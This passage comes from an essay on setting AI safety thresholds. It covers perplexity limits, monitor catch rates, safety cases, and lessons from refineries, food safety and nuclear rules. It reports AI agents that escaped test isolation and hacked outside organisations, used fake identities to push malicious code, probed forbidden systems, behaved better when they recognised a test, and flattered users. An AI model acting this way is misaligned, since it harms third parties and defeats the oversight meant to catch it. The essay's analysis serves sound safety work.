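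Twelve days later OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to respond. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track and share their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(the probability the model gave to each actual token)

A perfect predictor would score zero. If the score uses natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

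According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could trigger rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

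He therefore proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. A developer should be allowed to pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor what its models do.

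A threshold that detects control failure would combine a capability threshold with a process threshold. Perplexity would determine when a developer has to stop, and evidence about monitoring would determine when it can continue. A hypothetical rule might forbid a developer to train a model below 0.70 until independent testers had planted 7,300 violations and the developer's monitors had caught at least 95% of them.

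The combination makes sense if OpenAI's November study is right, because better prediction brings a model closer to the limit and also tends to make it harder to monitor. But testers could only test models within the limit, and the model that most needs monitoring would not exist yet. They could test a model as its training approached the limit, but reinforcement learning usually comes later and could still change the result.

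### No value and no enforcer

OpenAI's proposal names a quantity to measure and part of the action to take, but not the value that would trigger it. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that didn't. Pachocki's essay had the same gaps. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that the milestone, the way to measure it and the body that would verify it are unspecified.

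Critics also doubt that one perplexity figure could apply to every company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total score of 1,000 before dividing by the number of tokens. The model that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 1,600 scores 0.625 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68.

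This problem looks solvable. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test set and the same way of dividing text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that other companies could report the score per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model divides the text.

Abilities that perplexity misses are harder to deal with. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone would have permitted all of that progress.

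Some safety researchers still welcome the measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calls perplexity a natural metric for limits on the pace of development. A METR colleague, writing in a personal capacity, considers it much better than training compute because much of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The disagreement about perplexity is over where developers would have to stop, and much less work has gone into what would let them continue. "Monitorability" could mean the share of planted violations that a monitor catches, a score on OpenAI's own tests or the existence of a new kind of monitor, and a developer could pass one of these while failing another. If each developer chose its own test, planted its own violations and judged its own result, a shared limit would still leave the most important decision, whether to continue, to each developer.

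## Does crossing a process threshold predict harm, and does staying within it rule harm out?

A falling catch rate shows that a monitor has got worse, but only with records of actual harm can we tell whether more people get hurt as a result. The evidence suggests that breaching a process threshold raises the chance of harm when the measure and the harm lie on the same causal path. Staying within the threshold does much less to rule harm out, because harm often comes by a path that nobody was measuring.

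### Minor accidents and major ones

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle and inferred that they could prevent deaths by reducing the small accidents at its base. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents from 297 companies and got a different triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

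Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his case files seem not to have survived. But if the ratio were stable, minor and fatal injuries would rise and fall together, and they don't always. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2018, from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years. Employers may have become less willing to record minor injuries, which would explain part of the gap but would also make the count of minor injuries an even worse guide to fatal ones.

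This is probably because most minor injuries come from hazards that rarely kill anyone. A refinery could halve the number of sprained ankles among its workers without making an explosion any less likely.

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that near misses and serious accidents of the same kind tend to have the same causes. In 2004 Wright and van der Schaaf compared near misses on British railways with incidents that caused damage or injury, and found that only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. In 2015 Linda Bellamy analysed Dutch workplace accidents and found that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied widely between hazards. Small accidents could still help to explain big ones if both involved the same hazard.

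For the coding agent, this means an intrusion attempt that gets past the monitor is evidence about serious intrusions, even if the isolated environment stops it. Sessions in which the agent accidentally deletes a customer's file don't provide such evidence, however many there are.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, and far below the industry average.

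The equipment that was supposed to prevent such a release had been in poor condition for years. On the day of the explosion, a gauge gave a false reading of the liquid level and a separate alarm failed to sound. In most of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the level or the pressure in the tower had been abnormally high. The vent stack from which the liquid escaped had released flammable vapour eight times between 1994 and 2004. These were near misses for the same kind of accident, and the refinery investigated few of them.

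A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The injury rate mostly measured harm from falls and cuts. A process threshold on abnormal startups would have given a much better warning.

The Safety Board recommended that the industry develop better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard called RP 754. It sorts events into four tiers, which have rough equivalents for the coding agent:

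| Tier | What a refinery counts | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a set quantity | Serious intrusions |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Intrusions that do little damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as operating outside safe limits | Attempts that the monitor missed and the isolated environment stopped |
| 4 | Lapses in discipline and management, such as overdue inspections | Skipped monitor tests and unanswered alerts |

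Like Heinrich's categories, the tiers form a triangle, but they all concern one hazard, the escape of dangerous material. Companies report the first two tiers publicly. They use the other two mainly internally, and each site defines its own measures for them. This lets managers choose measures that fit their plant, but it makes it hard to test whether sites with many tier 3 events later have more tier 1 events.

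### Leafy greens

Stricter process thresholds for American growers of lettuce and spinach have not prevented further outbreaks. Lytton's *Known Unknowns* (2024) reports more than 100 outbreaks linked to leafy greens since the early 1980s. It describes a cycle in which an outbreak causes financial losses, the losses lead to stricter standards, and another outbreak follows.

In 2006, bacteria on spinach made about 200 people ill and killed three. California's growers responded with standards that limited *E. coli* in irrigation water to an average of 126 per 100 millilitres. Most *E. coli* are harmless, but they indicate faecal contamination. The EPA had derived the figure for swimming in fresh water, where it corresponded to about eight illnesses per 1,000 swimmers. The growers were using a harm limit for swimmers as a process threshold for lettuce, although nobody knew how many illnesses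 it implied for people who ate the lettuce.

In 2018, romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, made 210 people ill and killed five. The following year, growers agreed to treat surface water before spraying it on crops close to harvest. Late in 2019, romaine from California's Salinas Valley made another 167 people ill.

Lytton argues that scientists have been unable to reliably quantify the risk of illness from any particular source of farm water, so no number can be justified as the line between safe and unsafe. Congress demanded science-based rules anyway, and regulators pretended that the science existed. The Food and Drug Administration put the figure of 126 into a national rule in 2015, postponed enforcing it, and in 2024 replaced it with a requirement that farms assess the hazards around their water.

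Outbreaks have continued, but there might have been more without the standards, and genetic testing now links cases that investigators would once have missed. Investigators often can't trace an outbreak to one field, so they seldom know whether the water used there would have passed. Still, growers can't treat a passing water test as proof that their lettuce is safe. When a hazard can't be measured, Lytton recommends precautions that verifiably reduce harm and produce new information about the risk.

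### Three incidents in AI testing

Most of the known AI incidents of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, where evaluators gave models hacking tasks with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Three accounts are detailed enough to compare: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

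| | Control that failed or was missing | Harm | Check that could have shown it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation from the internet failed, and no reasoning monitor was running | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data | Share of runs that a monitor covers |
| Anthropic, from April | A misconfiguration left test machines connected to the internet | Models breached three organisations and reached several hundred rows of one's production data | A connection test before each evaluation |
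| AISI, July | Evaluators had allowed internet access, with no live monitoring built for the test | None found | A live count of actions outside the test's scope |

OpenAI's monitors later proved very effective on records of the incident, but they weren't running during the evaluations that led to the breach, so they caught nothing at the time. A threshold on their catch rate alone would have missed this problem. A company therefore has to multiply the catch rate by the share of activity that the monitor reads. If the coding agent's monitor catches 95% of the violations in the sessions it reads but reads only 60% of sessions, it catches about 57% of all violations.

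OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity with more than a day to spare. That is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also objects that detecting a problem in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them.

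People had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent gain internet access it was not allowed to have in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the compromised system offline and repair it, but evaluations resumed on 7 July.

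OpenAI had the measurement in June but no fixed response to it, which its later alert rule is meant to provide. A rule that stopped the run at any unauthorized internet access would probably have prevented the breach. But OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts were followed by no harm, and without that number nobody can say how well such an alert predicts harm. Outside investigators couldn't determine this either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes.

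After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It found that the models had breached real organisations in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Failed isolation was therefore dangerous, but it rarely led to a breach.

Looking for harm is therefore an inefficient way to find the fault. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An engineer who tried to open a web page from the test machine would have found the fault on the first attempt. Nobody tried this, and the earliest breach went unnoticed from April until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either.

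Other companies had the same kind of failure. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that its model had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and hacked another company. Irregular, the contractor that ran Meta's test, was also Anthropic's partner. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

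No control broke in AISI's tests, which deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. The institute ran a set of cybersecurity tasks 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

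*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger comes from how the components and people interact. AISI's case fits this description. Its evaluators had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. No threshold on the existing controls would have detected that. A rule that permissions expire with each new generation of models might have, as might live monitoring that raised an alarm at the first action outside the test's scope. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July.

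AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. These ten runs would have counted as a success under a harm limit.

In each of the three accounts, a control had failed or was missing before the agents acted against outsiders. This supports using process thresholds, but less strongly than it seems to, because evaluations with the same faults but no consequences mostly go unreported.

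### Passing every test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized that this could endanger people's mental health.

The update had passed its release checks. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and couldn't quantify their concern. It gave more weight to the good scores and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

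The tests worked, but none measured sycophancy, and one may have favored the sycophantic model because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company has since added sycophancy to its release tests, which should catch a repeat but not a new problem that nobody has thought to test for.

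Tests can also miss harm that develops slowly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a system can be safe in static tests and become unsafe over long conversations or as it accumulates stored memories. They worry that people trust a system more after each satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Their paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, but the concern applies to a monitor that has passed its weekly test for two years.

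### Models that recognize tests

A test of a model's behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI says its models get better at recognizing tests with every generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), so a new model may recognize a simulated environment that its predecessor did not. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

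Models may behave well only when they think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example from a test environment that tempted models to cheat on a task. When the experimenter added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Under a 10% threshold, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the line and failed without it. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

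OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a study published the same month. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

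A model's belief about the purpose of the test apparently mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions, in which case ignoring a warning might be the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

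Together, these results show that tests can err in either direction, and that the error can change between one version of a model and the next. This is harder to correct for than a consistent bias. If tests always made models look five times safer than they are, a developer could tighten its threshold fivefold. It is also uncertain how many tests models recognize as tests. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic warns that models may recognize tests, and understand how they are monitored, better than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

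For the coding agent, the company can rely less on such tests by taking measurements from real sessions where possible. Planted violations are still useful for testing whether the monitor reacts, but they don't show how often the agent would attempt an intrusion on its own.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The usual short version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it normally tracks something that people care about. Once people are rewarded for moving the measure, they look for the easiest way to do so, which often leaves the other thing unchanged. A site manager with a bonus for few injuries can earn it by making the site safer or by discouraging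 workers from reporting injuries.

A test score can overstate a monitor's performance without any dishonesty. Suppose the coding agent's engineers build 20 versions of the monitor, each of which truly catches 95% of violations. They test each version on 400 planted violations and keep the one with the best score. By chance alone, the winner will score about 97% on average. The engineers will believe they have improved the monitor when they have only selected a lucky result. If they tested the winner on 400 new violations, it would score about 95%.

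AI adds a complication because the model being tested was trained with rewards for high scores. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Training had rewarded some of these attempts because they led to correct answers. During the incident, many agents already had the answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The version OpenAI was using didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

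A rise in the rate of such probing would have been a good process threshold, and OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training. But if developers then train models to keep that rate down, the models may learn to probe less, or to probe in ways the monitor doesn't recognize. A developer can guard against this by keeping some measurements out of training and using them only to check the models.

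Kroll and colleagues describe the same process in organisations, where staff can come to perform risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. A weekly monitor test can also become an end in itself if people stop asking whether the planted violations resemble real ones.

### What near misses would have to predict

Defenders of process thresholds reasonably argue that near misses are the only plentiful data on rare harm. The coding agent's company can count missed attempts every week, but to check its harm limit directly, it would need three years without a serious intrusion.

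But even plentiful data can mislead, because a low count of near misses may mean either that few happened or that people reported few of them. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. There were too few fatal crashes for a firm conclusion, but one explanation is that careful airlines report more incidents. AI companies could have the same problem, since they won't record unauthorized actions they don't look for. Anthropic, for example, found its six runs only because it went back to look for them.

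To show that near misses predict harm, analysts would need records from many AI products, with a common definition of a near miss, the number of sessions each count covers, and some measure of how hard each company looks for near misses. They would then check whether products with more near misses per session in one year did more harm in the next. They would also need to check whether harm falls after a repair. If a company halves its missed attempts by improving its monitor and intrusions fall too, the link is probably causal.

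Testing whether near misses predict serious intrusions takes a lot of data, but pooling data from many agents could make it practical. Suppose half of all coding agents have a high rate of near misses and half have a low rate, and the first group causes twice as many serious intrusions per session. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, analysts would need about 70 serious intrusions in total. At an average of one serious intrusion per agent per year, that would take 70 years with a single agent, but two years with 35 similar agents.

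Testing one step of the path to harm at a time could give an earlier answer. Attempts that get past the monitor should predict escapes from the isolated environment. These escapes, including harmless ones, are common enough to study within a single company. If the company found no such link, it would have little reason to think its catch rate was related to serious intrusions.

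## How can a process threshold be derived from a limit on harm?

A company that knows how often each step on the path to harm occurs can calculate how much harm to expect. It can also work backwards from the most harm it will tolerate to the share of failures it must catch. American nuclear regulators have required a similar calculation since the 1960s, and international food guidance has included one since the 2000s. These methods depend on a model of how harm occurs, so errors in the model carry over into the thresholds.

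### Settings inside a nuclear safety limit

An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant operates. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, requires these limits to be derived from the plant's safety analysis, a study of what could go wrong and how the plant would respond.

The outermost value is the safety limit, which restricts a variable such as pressure to protect one of the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the safety limit is also 1,325. Exceeding it might hurt nobody, so even the safety limit limits harm only indirectly.

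Other values sit inside it. In this illustration, only the 1,325 is real:

| Value | Pressure | What follows when the reactor crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 1,325 | The operator shuts the reactor down and needs the NRC's permission to restart |
| Automatic trip setting | 1,060 | Protective devices shut the reactor down |
| Operating condition | 1,020 | The operator shuts down or takes a remedial action that the specifications allow |

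The rule requires the trip to be set so that the devices correct the problem before pressure reaches the safety limit of 1,325. Pressure keeps rising briefly after the devices act. If it could rise by another 220 and the gauge could read 20 too low, the highest usable setting is 1,325 − 220 − 20 = 1,085. A setting of 1,060 leaves an extra margin of 25.

The operating condition keeps an assumption behind that calculation true. The analysts calculated the pressure rise of 220 for a reactor that starts at 1,020 or less. If the reactor ran at a higher pressure, the rise might be larger, and the trip setting might be too high.

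Operating conditions also cover equipment. Specifications commonly give an operator 72 hours to repair one of two emergency cooling systems before the reactor has to shut down. The operator must also test the equipment regularly. The test is a process threshold because the operator has to act if the automatic trip doesn't work, even if the pressure has never changed.

A newer American nuclear rule links operating limits to harm more explicitly. According to the eCFR, it requires operating limits wherever exceeding them could disable a safety function that the plant needs to meet its safety criteria. Those criteria restrict how much radioactive material an accident could release.

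### From tolerated illness to a cooking temperature

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for the FAO and the World Health Organization, begins its guidance on managing microbes with the level of illness that a country tolerates. Officials convert that level into a food safety objective, the highest concentration of a microbe that food may contain when someone eats it. They can then set a target for each earlier step, such as the end of cooking.

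In an invented example, a country tolerates one illness per million servings of a meat product, and each bacterium swallowed has a one-in-a-million chance of making someone ill. A serving may then contain one bacterium on average, or 0.01 per gram for a 100-gram serving. Bacteria multiply tenfold during storage, so the target after cooking is 0.001 per gram. The raw meat contains 1,000 per gram, so cooking has to reduce the number a millionfold.

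Food microbiologists do this calculation in powers of ten:

starting level − reductions + increases ≤ food safety objective

3 − 6 + 1 = −2

Heating food at 70°C for two minutes reduces *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator, by about a millionfold. If the bacterium in the example is equally sensitive to heat, the producer can use "70°C for two minutes" as its critical limit, which a worker can check with a thermometer without knowing illness rates.

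The method also shows when a producer can relax one control by tightening another. If the product is stored cold enough to stop all growth, cooking only needs to reduce the bacteria 100,000-fold. But estimates of how many people each bacterium makes ill are usually very uncertain, and governments have seldom stated how much illness they tolerate precisely enough to start the calculation. Many food limits, such as those for *Salmonella* in slaughterhouses, are still based on what good producers achieve.

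### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Campos and colleagues propose a similar method for AI. Their rule about Cybench scores pairs a key risk indicator (the score) with a key control indicator (the security level). A risk model connects each pair to the tolerated risk, so fixing any two of the three values determines the third.

To build the connection, they suggest asking experts questions with concrete answers. For example, which cybersecurity task would a model have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company? Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would then have a known meaning in terms of risk.

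A control indicator can combine several safeguards in one number, so a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. If the developer can't reach the required value, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development. They expect this rule to matter often, because few safeguards work against the worst AI risks. In practice, a developer may have to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit what its models can do.

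### The coding agent, worked backwards

For this calculation, the coding agent attempts an intrusion in one session in a million, or 100 times a year. The isolated environment is leakier than in the earlier examples and stops 90% of the attempts that the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 95%, five attempts get past it, and the company should expect half a serious intrusion a year:

100 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

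The tolerated level is one. Replacing the 95% with an unknown catch rate c gives the lowest rate that meets it:

100 × (1 − c) × (1 − 0.90) ≤ 1

c ≥ 0.90

So the catch rate may not fall below 90%. That figure depends on the other two, as Campos and colleagues' three-way relationship implies:

| Attempts a year | Lowest catch rate if isolation stops 90% | Lowest catch rate if isolation stops 99% |
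|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% |
| 200 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The company's existing minimum catch rate of 95% is enough for up to 200 attempts a year, so it can use the number of attempts as a risk indicator alongside the catch rate. With 200 attempts and a 95% catch rate, the monitor would flag about 190 a year. If it flags more, the company needs a better monitor, better isolation or fewer sessions. Staff have to estimate the total number of attempts by dividing the number flagged by the current catch rate, because a monitor that is getting worse also flags fewer.

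The calculated minimum of 90% corresponds to the reactor's safety limit. The weekly alarm, which sounds at 366 catches out of 400 (91.5%), corresponds to the trip setting. The monitor's usual catch rate of 95% corresponds to the reactor's normal operating level.

The company can also derive a limit on how long the monitor may be out of service. Without the monitor, the expected rate rises from 0.5 to 10 serious intrusions a year. If the monitor were down for more than about 19 days in a year, the expected total for that year would exceed the limit of one. A sensible company would allow much less downtime, since 19 days would use up the whole margin.

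The company may not be able to allocate the whole tolerated level to this one danger. Campos and colleagues describe tolerated risk as a budget that a developer divides among different capabilities. If the company tolerates one intrusion and reserves 0.3 of it for deliberate misuse by customers, 0.7 remains for intrusions that the agent starts itself, and the lowest acceptable catch rate rises to 93%.

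### When both controls fail together

The calculation assumes that isolation stops 90% of the attempts that the monitor misses, not just 90% of all attempts. If the two controls tend to fail on the same attempts, the half-intrusion of margin disappears quickly:

| Share of missed attempts that get out | Expected serious intrusions at a 95% catch rate | Lowest acceptable catch rate |
|---|---|---|
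| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 98% |
| 100% | 5 | 99% |

Isolation could still stop 90% of all attempts in every row. In the last row, ten of the 100 attempts can get past isolation, and those ten include all five that the monitor misses.

In the second row, a correlation of only about 0.08 between the two failures is enough to eliminate the margin. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation in the incident log of a company that expects one serious intrusion every two years.

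The company can test directly whether any margin remains. Its monitor misses about 20 of the 400 violations planted in each weekly test. Staff could replay the missed violations in a copy of the isolated environment and count how many get out. After three weeks they would have replayed about 60. If the true share that get out were 20%, a count of six or fewer would occur only about 3% of the time, so a result that low would be reasonable evidence that some margin remains. However, planted violations may be easier to contain than real ones.

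OpenAI's isolation failed again in September 2026, this time with a monitor running. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The case shows that a monitor can compensate for failed isolation, but one case is little evidence of how often it will.

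A model update can also raise all three rates at once. If a new version attempts twice as many intrusions, evades the monitor twice as often and escapes isolation twice as often, expected intrusions rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. Any one of these changes alone would have raised them only to 1, the company's limit.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out such a calculation, with its assumptions and evidence, so that others can challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. The main claim of a safety case is therefore about harm, but most of the evidence a developer can collect is about controls.

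The coding agent's safety case would claim that the company should expect no more than one serious intrusion a year. That would rest on four narrower claims:

- the agent attempts at most 200 intrusions a year
- the monitor catches at least 95% of them
- at most one in ten of the missed attempts gets out
- the planted violations are similar enough to real ones to support the second and third claims

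The weekly tests support the second claim, but without the other three claims they are of little use for estimating expected intrusions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this kind of gap in published work on AI safety cases. One framework offers only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

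OpenAI wrote on 28 September 2026 that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines consist largely of process requirements. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track whether models recognize tests, with specific "blocking thresholds". Both would help with the coding agent's fourth claim, which is the hardest to support. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers who lead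 the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient, which is the right question if controls can fail together. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Although someone still has to give the order, this is much closer to a reactor trip than the 30-minute limits in OpenAI's August alert rule.

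Earlier in the year, Feakins and colleagues criticized AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers also run tests, but they base their safety argument mainly on the engineering decisions they made throughout development. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training. They don't cover deployment, though the November reviews do.

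They also worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Vetoes make this less likely, but everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to train the model. Outside assessors may help more. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

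The objection most relevant to thresholds is that frontier AI has no published standards for setting derived safety requirements, which are the specific demands on each part of a system that follow from the overall safety goal. The 90% catch rate is one such requirement. In other industries, engineers rely on published standards for much of this step. A carmaker, for instance, can look up how rigorous its work on a component must be, given the danger if that component fails. Feakins and colleagues count the lack of such standards among the greatest difficulties in writing a safety case for frontier AI. OpenAI also hasn't published how much harm it would tolerate, so outsiders can't calculate how good its monitor needs to be.

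The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks that implementing them fully would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems fair, because a developer that has to write down why its controls are adequate will at least find out where it has no argument.

### Which should come first?

Campos and colleagues want the limit on harm to be set first, ideally by a regulator with democratic legitimacy. Without it, nobody can explain why a monitor should catch 95% of violations and not 80% or 99%. They also worry that without a limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards gradually become inadequate. The coding agent example supports both points. If half the missed attempts get out, the harm limit requires a catch rate of 98%. A company that had picked 95% without such a limit would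 see no reason to change it.

But the derived catch rate depends heavily on estimates that the company can't check before launch. If its figure of 100 attempts a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the lowest acceptable catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. An engineer can't use a range that wide to decide whether the monitor is good enough.

The main reason to start with process thresholds is that the company can measure its catch rate before it has any customers and set a minimum based on what a good monitor achieves. The action level for lead in tap water works in much the same way. For the coding agent, a minimum of 95% would expose a failing monitor even if no one had agreed on how many intrusions to tolerate. But it would not require the company to act if attempts rose to 10,000 a year and expected intrusions rose to 50. It could also lead the company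 to spend heavily on the monitor when better isolation would prevent more harm for less money.

A company can avoid the worst of both problems by using both numbers and publishing the calculation that links them. It would start with the 95% it can measure, calculate that this implies half an intrusion a year, and list the findings that would require it to recalculate: more than 200 attempts a year, more than 20% of missed attempts getting out, or a new model. A poor first estimate would be acceptable if the company replaced it as data came in. Food regulators do something similar when they set a residue limit from field trials and then check it against the acceptable intake.

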